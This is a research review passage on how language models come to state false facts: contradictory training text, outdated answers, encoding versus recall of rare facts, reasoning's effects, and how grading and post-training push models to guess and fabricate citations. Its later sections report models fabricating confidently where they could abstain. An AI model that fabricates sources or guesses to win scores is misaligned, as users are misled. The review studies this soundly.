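A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers are possible. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The errors were random in one version of the training set, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

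| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the error in training | Random errors: pairwise wins | False rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

In the largest of these models, the correct answer had a 9-percentage-point advantage over frequency matching. On the pairwise test, the advantage was 37 points, about four times as large. Small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so the correct answer's low share in the smaller models doesn't show a preference for errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on correct answers only, the correct answer's share was just 64.1% on a similar test.

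Krestnikov's earlier draft relied on the pairwise test. In one experiment, increasing the number of false rules from one to two raised the rate of pairwise wins from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov took this as evidence that models favour whichever set of answers is easier to compress. When the same models were measured with the new method, the share of the correct answer was about 48% with one false rule and with two, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim in the current version.

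The remaining advantage may be specific to subjects that follow rules, such as maths, where a model can work out the correct answer but can't predict a random error. A model can't predict either the true or the false version of an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, so these results give no reason to expect true dates to have an advantage.

#### Whether the criticism applies to writing style

Li and colleagues also used a pairwise score, but the problem of many possible errors mostly doesn't affect it because each style gave one fixed value for each detail, in the same number of biographies. A model that matched these frequencies would give both values equal probability, so it would score about 50%. Newspapers against scientific reports and social media against novels also gave even results, as a fair test should when there is no preference.

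Li and colleagues found separately that Llama 2 learned more quickly from newspapers and scientific reports than from the other styles. If it had only partly learned the dates in the novels, it would have spread some of their probability over other dates, and the newspaper dates would have won more comparisons. The score doesn't show whether this happened or whether the model learned both dates well and favoured one. It also counts narrow and wide margins equally, so a score of 63.9% doesn't mean that the newspaper version had 63.9% of the probability.

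### Errors that many sources share

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions tended to be shorter, and shorter text usually has a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, in which the correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against a consistent false rule.

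One false rule was an exception. It changed only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer's share against this rule was 55.6% in the model with 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Models therefore often fail to filter out consistent errors, and it is unclear when they succeed.

Text about real subjects gave similar results. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing words consistently throughout, such as every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original a higher probability than its altered version in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

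When a consistent false rule was more common in the training data than the correct one, the models usually assigned a higher probability to the false solution. They did so in 72% of pairs when the false rule made up 60% of the training examples, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

The difference between scattered and shared errors matters for ordinary facts too. Suppose ten documents give the correct date of a battle and ten others each give a different wrong date. A frequency-matching model assigns the correct date a probability of 50% and each wrong date 5%, so always picking the most probable answer gives the correct date. If the ten wrong documents all gave the same date, the two dates would be tied. Scattered errors can therefore help a model answer correctly, but a correct answer reached this way is not evidence that the model prefers truth.

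#### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely under the distribution of a model's training text. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet.

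Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions that had the same sentence structure but did not involve a common misconception, which supports the view that they were imitating common falsehoods.

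The scores don't estimate how often models repeat misconceptions in general, because Lin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They selected 437 of them by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Answers such as "No comment" also counted as truthful, so a model could score well while giving little information. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the models in its main results date from 2021 or earlier, and most weren't trained as assistants. Lin and colleagues also didn't count how many training documents supported each answer, so the test can't show how common an error has to be before a model repeats it.

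### Two answers in the same weights

A model that gives one of two conflicting answers may still have learned the other. Pham and colleagues looked for both answers in the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that lead to each prediction. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate layer's output into a provisional prediction.

One copy of each model was trained on contradictory biographies and another on only one version. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions of the next word became steadily more certain through the middle layers. In about the last eight layers, the predictions of the copy trained on contradictions became less certain again as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

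To test whether these layers affected the answer, Pham and colleagues used *activation patching*, in which researchers replace some of the numbers a model calculates for one prompt with those from another prompt or another model, then check whether the output changes. They took cases in which the model had given the second version of a biography and replaced the output of about 30 attention heads with values from the copy trained only on the first version. This switched 68 to 98% of the answers to the first version.

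The same method worked less well for real subjects. When Pham and colleagues trained the models on original and altered passages about real people and works, patching switched only 35 to 61% of the answers. Many of these subjects had probably appeared in the models' original training data, so the researchers could no longer control how often each answer appeared. They found no single set of components that determined the answer for every contradiction. The results suggest that separate components retrieve the two answers and that the stronger signal determines the output, but the researchers studied only attention heads and ran each experiment once.

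### Outdated answers

A source can also be correct when it is written and later become out of date. Documents from different years may correctly name different people as a country's president, and a question that gives no date doesn't indicate which documents apply. The earlier answer may have an advantage because it has had more time to accumulate in text.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) define *parametric temporal conflict* as a model favouring an outdated answer although it can produce the newer one when the question includes a date. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder (heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches) from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

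When asked who holds a position, the models gave the earlier office-holder a higher probability than the later one in 53 to 54% of cases. Hossain and colleagues then asked the same question with a date from the newer person's term. They kept the cases in which the newer name had an average log probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5% per token. Between 28% and 66% of cases met this threshold, depending on the model. Of these, 4 to 10% met the definition of a temporal conflict. The rate was highest for heads of state.

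This accounts for only a small part of the models' preference for earlier office-holders. Between 101 and 596 cases per model met the definition, or roughly 2 to 13% of those in which the model favoured the earlier name. In the rest, the model may not have learned the newer fact, or may have learned it but failed to produce it even when given a date. A model that had learned little about either person would also be expected to show a preference close to 50%.

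In the conflict cases, adding a date such as "In 2024:" before the question made the newer answer more probable 61 to 81% of the time. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned the newer fact. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had selected these cases by checking that a question with a date favoured the newer answer. The result mainly shows that adding a date often still works when the wording changes. Instructing the models to answer with the current fact worked in only 15 to 42% of cases.

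Hossain and colleagues also used activation patching, copying one layer's activations from the dated question to the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched 72 to 85% of the answers. That layer was near the end of each model, where much of the computation that determines the answer is already complete, so copying it partly copies the answer itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the two answers diverge than of why the models usually give the outdated one.

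A practical fix would need to detect these conflicts without knowing the correct answer. A classifier attempting this from the models' internal calculations scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models wrote freely, they often gave definitions or other text without naming anybody, and none of the interventions consistently produced the newer name. The main results therefore describe the relative probability of two supplied names more than the text users would read.

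#### Changing and disputed facts

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used 5,689 questions to compare stable facts with facts that change or that people dispute. They classed a fact as stable if Wikidata recorded no edits to it, and as changing if it recorded more than one. For disputed facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for edits in which one user replaced a word and another changed it back. They filtered out likely vandalism and had people check the resulting questions.

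If contradictory training text leaves a model with competing answers, its answers should vary more on facts that change or are disputed. Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the *semantic entropy*, which is higher when the probability is spread over more meanings. The averages were as follows.

| Model | Stable facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
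|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Only Mistral had higher entropy on both changing and disputed facts than on stable ones, and the difference for changing facts was small. Entropy also can't distinguish competing answers from a lack of knowledge, because both make a model's answers vary. Most of the stable facts in this test were obscure, and the models answered few questions about them correctly.

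*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and found an error in the scoring code. For questions without a supporting passage, the code had also compared the answers with deliberately wrong substitutes, which lowered the scores. Correcting this raised Llama 2's measured accuracy on stable facts from 13% to 23%, which is still low.

They also found that many facts labelled as changing on the basis of edit counts were stable. A film's director doesn't normally change after release, but Wikidata users may edit the entry to correct it or to distinguish between people with similar names. Some of the questions about supposedly changing facts therefore had only one correct answer throughout the training period.

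The labels also affect whether a supplied document can correct an outdated answer. When Marjanović and colleagues gave models passages with altered answers, the models adopted the alteration less often for changing facts than for stable ones (61% versus 78% in Llama 2). *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a published keynote by one of the DYNAMICQA researchers, describes a fact's tendency to change as the most consistent sign that a model will resist a correction. However, the original correlation was weak, at −0.27 in Llama 2.

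Fierro and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 with MULAN, a test that classes facts as changeable or fixed by their type, with job titles as changeable and birthplaces as fixed. Dey and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's questions. Changing facts were easier to update on the MULAN questions with either method, but results on the DYNAMICQA questions were mixed. The disagreement therefore comes largely from how the two tests chose their questions, and there is little basis for saying that models generally resist corrections about changing facts more than corrections about fixed ones.

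### Claims that no source made

The wrong answers described so far mostly repeat errors or outdated facts from the training text. A model could also combine two sources into a claim that neither made. If one document gives Chopin's birthday as 22 February and another gives 1 March, a model might write 22 March.

A model can blend two dates because it chooses the day and the month in separate steps. A model that has learned both dates properly should still avoid the mistake, since "22" makes "February" much more probable than "March". Blending should therefore be more likely when a model has learned the parts of an answer but not which ones belong together. The bigram models in Miao and Kearns' experiments could confuse films in this way because they looked only at the previous item.

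There is little direct evidence of how often contradictory sources lead to blended claims. Pham, Li and Hossain and their colleagues all compared the probabilities of known answers, so their main tests wouldn't detect a blend. Niimi gives an example of a reference assembled from several real papers, but the sources were on different works and didn't contradict one another. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "amalgamated hallucinations", but applies the term to cases in which a model wrongly combines facts or conditions from a single prompt. Overshadowing replaces a rare answer with a common one and needn't produce a new combination.

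The results on writing style provide some indirect evidence that a model may mix details from contradictory sources. When newspapers and novels disagreed, Llama 2 favoured the newspaper version for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. If these percentages cover the same people, the model must have favoured the newspaper's birth date and the novel's employer for at least 25% of them. For those people, a biography that used the more probable version of each detail would match neither source. Li and colleagues tested the details separately, though, and a model writing a whole biography might keep to the version it started with.

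In Pham and colleagues' experiments, contradictions don't seem to have pushed the models towards a third answer. The models assigned 69 to 84% of the probability to the two contradictory versions combined, compared with 60 to 66% to the single version when a detail had only one. But each university or employer was a single invented name, which left little to blend into a third answer.

Krestnikov's maths experiments show another way that contradictory training can produce new errors. In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer had 59.0% of the probability when compared with all possible errors and 77.6% when compared only with the error in the training text. These averages imply that the error in the training text had about 17% and errors that appeared nowhere in training had about 24%. A model of the same size trained only on correct answers gave less than 1% to such errors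 on a similar test. The first model had apparently learned what errors usually look like and could produce new ones, although these weren't necessarily blends of the two answers in its training text.

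## Testing whether a missing fact is absent or only hard to recall

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may still have the fact stored in its weights (*encoding*) without being able to produce it when asked (*recall*). When models named outdated office-holders in Hossain and colleagues' study, adding a date to the question often brought out the newer name. More training text or a larger model can help with a fact that isn't encoded, while a fact that is hard to recall may only need a different question or more computation when the model answers.

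### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measures encoding and recall separately. Its test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model gets the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. Four questions test recall without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask for the band. Each pair has one question in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four questions repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

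Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models every question eight times, both with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A model passes a question if it gives more correct than incorrect answers. Refusals and vague replies, which were under 5% of the total, don't count either way. Failing a question therefore means that at least half of the model's graded answers were false, not that it declined to answer.

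A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions without reasoning. It counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. These definitions give five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
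| Recall with reasoning: encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Reasoning reduced this share to 11–12%.

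The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but as known only if it passes every question. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks only direct questions, such as who the bassist is, would see recall fail on about 17% of the encoded facts, compared with about 35% when the reversed questions are included.

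Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger Gemma models recall a greater share of the facts they have encoded. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 1B recalled about 6% of its encoded facts, and the 27B model recalled about 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better, because recall failures became more common as the models grew. The larger model has more recall failures because it has encoded so many more facts.

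#### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the fifth of articles with the fewest page views, with popular facts, taken from the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying these rates gives direct recall of about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. Only three or four points of that 24-point difference come from the lower encoding rate for rare facts.

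This is probably because, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, a rare fact appears in few wordings, so a question about it is less likely to resemble any training text that states it.

Rarity increased Gemini 3 Pro's encoding failures proportionally more than its recall failures, even though the encoding gap was small. The model failed to encode 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, an elevenfold increase, while recall failures only a little more than doubled. Encoding failures were very uncommon in this test, but they could become the main problem with much rarer facts, as they already were for the smallest Gemma model.

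### Why reversed questions fail

Models often learn a fact in one direction only, which researchers call the *reversal curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning models on sentences about invented celebrities. One of these sentences, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), states that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. After training on sentences in this order, a small version of GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 99.9% of the time but never supplied the description from the name.

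The problem is milder in WikiProfile, where GPT-5 scores about nine points lower on reversed questions. The gap is probably smaller because many real facts appear in both orders in the training text.

The disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned the association in both directions but failed to recall it in one.

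A simpler explanation is that when "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the order in the article, and check whether the name matches. This only requires an association that works in one direction. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 models of four sizes could reverse a statement 97 to 100% of the time when the whole statement was in the prompt. Success in multiple choice is therefore good evidence that the fact is encoded, but it doesn't show that the model can get from the bassist to the band without help.

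### How reasoning helps a model recall

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. It isn't obvious why reasoning would help, since a question such as who played bass in a band has no steps to work through. For the strongest models, the figure for unencoded facts is based on very few facts, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5 mini failed the encoding test on several hundred facts, and the gap was still clear, with reasoning recovering 52% of the encoded facts and 19% of the unencoded ones. Part of the gap may exist because unencoded facts also tend to be harder in other ways.

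Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points on rare pages and 11.3 points on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made most models trained for it more consistent, in that they more often got all or nearly all of their eight answers right. These models should have become less consistent if reasoning had only made their answers more varied, so that more were right by luck. The larger Gemma models, which were only instructed to think step by step, did show the pattern expected from luck, as they were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time.

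#### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by changing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The model evidently uses the extra tokens for computation even when they contain no information, although on SimpleQA Verified the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

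Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the same two tests, so the meaningless text accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy when the model gives a single answer. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers sampled up to 100 answers and checked whether any was correct. Real reasoning then reached correct answers that the repeated phrase did not.

The second mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt, then turned reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning over many samples,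 and it worked much better than adding meaningless text of the same length.

Priming may also explain why reasoning helps with reversed questions. Models often list candidate answers as they reason, and once a model has written down a band's name, it can check who played bass in that band.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt found that models trained to reason do not, by default, reason about factual questions as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their reasoning on these questions.

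#### When reasoning adds errors

The related facts a model writes down may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both kinds of error. The difference was smaller but still present when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy with false intermediate facts against accuracy without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference.

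Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 8B's answers to trivia questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning corrected wrong answers to 11.7% of the questions but made right answers wrong on 7.5%. The newly wrong answers often followed phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that the model had encoded the fact, but only weakly.

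Some studies report that reasoning models fabricate more overall. Yao and colleagues found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) that five models trained on examples of reasoning scored 0.4 to 9.6 points lower on two factual tests than their non-reasoning counterparts. These pairs differ in training, so the extra training may have damaged recall even if reasoning itself helps. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models also fabricated more when asked about things that don't exist, where there is nothing to recall. But GPT-OSS-20B did not fabricate more when it had more room to reason, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

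*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced fabrication in Grok-3 mini and one other model but increased it in several more. A reduction doesn't always mean better recall, because a model can also fabricate less by declining to answer more often.

### Whether the facts were really encoded

Calderon and colleagues' main claim depends on their encoding test, which supplies about a hundred words of context that may let a model work out a fact it never stored. The text about Love and Money names the other three members, the city and the year, so a model that knows a lot about Glasgow's musicians in 1985 could guess the bassist. The researchers reduced this risk by turning off reasoning and by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to select answers that seemed hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14%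 of the facts, so the contexts alone rarely reveal the answer, but a larger model is better at guessing. Running the same test on articles about events after a model's training would show how often it can pass without having read the fact.

Smaller hints reveal less of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. When the answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But even a first token is a clue, just as someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

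To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared the first token of the correct answer with a wrong token that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that they had encoded some of the facts they got wrong, but the preference is too weak to show that they had encoded most of them.

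Another approach avoids hints by examining a model's internal activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge from these activations whether a proposed answer was correct. Across three models, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately than the models' own probabilities did, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Models therefore seem to differ a great deal in how much they know but don't express. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

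These methods have different weaknesses, and they all indicate that some wrong answers are recall failures. They give different estimates of how many.

### Which part of the long tail each study reaches

The finding that models encode 95–98% of facts comes from a favourable sample. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded and dropped any fact for which a web search turned up more than one possible answer. Even the least-viewed articles they used are on Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training text and many other websites copy, so few of these facts are likely to be singletons.

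Taking facts from obscure web pages doesn't necessarily solve this problem. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions from pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training text. Each question had at least two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August for Mother Teresa's birthday. The three strongest models gave no documented answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2 to 3% of the questions. But the researchers had kept only answers they could confirm in independent sources such as Wikipedia, so the facts were less rare than the pages. Even the best model gave all the documented answers to only 52.4% of the questions, which is another sign that one version of a disputed fact can keep a model from recalling the other.

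In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer facts. They searched OLMo 2's public training text for names that appeared exactly once and wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages containing them. A classifier using the model's activations scored 84%, while the model's own answers scored 54%. This suggests that even one mention can leave a trace in the weights, which is surprising because models needed many exposures to store invented facts fully. A faint trace may be enough to choose between options but not to produce an answer without them.

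The two scores measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall. Similar classifiers scored only 51 to 64% on questions about events after the models' training, which suggests that they detect something learned. However, Ye and colleagues kept only the later questions that the models consistently got wrong, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

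| Study | Rarest facts tested | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Facts on low-quality web pages that other sources confirm | Answer freely | 2–3% failures in the three strongest models |
| Calderon and colleagues | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of sampled Wikipedia articles | Complete the article, then answer without it | Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% and directly recalled about 60% |
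| Ye and colleagues | Facts about names that appear once in the training text | Choose an answer | 54% for OLMo 2's answers, 84% for a classifier |
| Smith and colleagues | References on a topic with 32 matching works | List ten references | DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 out of 1 |

The low score in the last row is compatible with models having encoded nearly all the facts on Wikipedia. Smith and colleagues, whose scaling fit covered only references, tested much more obscure material, and their task gave models almost no help with recall. A request for ten references on rural school dropout provides no title or author to start from, while every WikiProfile question names at least one of the two things that the fact connects.

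Smith and colleagues didn't test encoding, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may never have stored the missing papers, or it may have stored some of them but been unable to recall them from the topic alone. Giving the model the first few words of each title would help distinguish these possibilities. For small models, encoding is probably still the main obstacle, since Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of even the well-covered facts in WikiProfile.

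## Comparing models before and after post-training: why a gap becomes a confident answer

A model that hasn't stored a fact, or can't recall it, could still say that it doesn't know. Results for two open models on *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, show how much this matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, so they seem to know about the same amount. But Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and gave false descriptions of 30.0% of the subjects, while Gemma declined less than 3% of the time and gave false descriptions of 58.7%.

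### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The singleton theorem explains errors in base models, but Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises its expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they checked graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth could give some credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains fabrications.

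Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the question, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. With a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, so answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and is worthwhile. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

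The penalty can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Their scores per 100 questions would be as follows.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
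|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 points (*t* = 0.75) | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model despite making almost three times as many errors. With either penalty, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight older models on SimpleQA in the same way. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but fell to sixth with a one-point penalty. This put it below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly and skipped three-quarters of them.

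This arithmetic shows that common tests favour guessing, but not how much fabrication they cause. Testing a model doesn't change its weights, but the grading can affect them indirectly, when developers keep the training methods that score best, or directly, when they use the same kind of grading as a reward in training. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different grading rules to measure either effect.

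### Telling models the threshold

The proposal also depends on models being able to apply a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at three stages of post-training. Each prompt stated the threshold and told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below it. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were as follows.

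| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The wording strongly affected the models' responses, but the threshold value had almost no effect. Without the reply line, the models even abstained slightly less often as the threshold rose. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, declining at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

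Moon also trained one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. So a high abstention rate can be a learned response to a style of prompt, with little connection to what the model knows.

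Larger models may do better. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that never answers.

Moon compared the stages of post-training and found that models became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points from the stage that trains on example answers to the next, which trains on preferences between answers, while accuracy barely changed. After Moon rescaled the probabilities, both stages were about equally well calibrated, so preference training seems to have made the models' probabilities more extreme while preserving their information about which answers were likely to be right. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning were consistent with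 Moon's.

### Citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi compared fabrication across stages of post-training in two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2. The tests covered each base model, a version trained on example answers, a version further trained on preferences, and the final release.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third about real works with few citations, and a third about works that don't exist. Every model answered every question under each of four prompts. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest.

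On the obscure but real works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. A large part of this rise comes from the final releases citing more often. For OLMo 2, 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final release's. The base models had the same gaps in their knowledge but seldom gave citations that would reveal them, so their low rate doesn't mean that the citations they did give were accurate.

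Before collecting the data, Naboulsi registered a prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works. If training rewards answers that look well supported, fabrication should earn the most reward when a real source exists but the model can't recall it. Instead, fabrication rose about as much for obscure works as for famous ones, with no statistically significant difference. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction.

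#### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from Naboulsi, who kept the model's weights fixed and compared a plain question with one that also asked for at least two academic citations.

| Models | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. When the request asked for a longer answer but didn't mention sources, fabrication in post-trained models rose only to about 45%, so length explains a small part of the effect. The number of citations explains more, because an answer with three citations has more chances to include a false one than an answer with one.

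When asked for citations, post-trained models fabricated more in both the original and the enlarged sample, while base models fabricated less, but less consistently. The fabrication rate of the Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of the three added models, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's. With all 15 models, the difference between the two groups was 41.5 points.

#### Reward or following instructions

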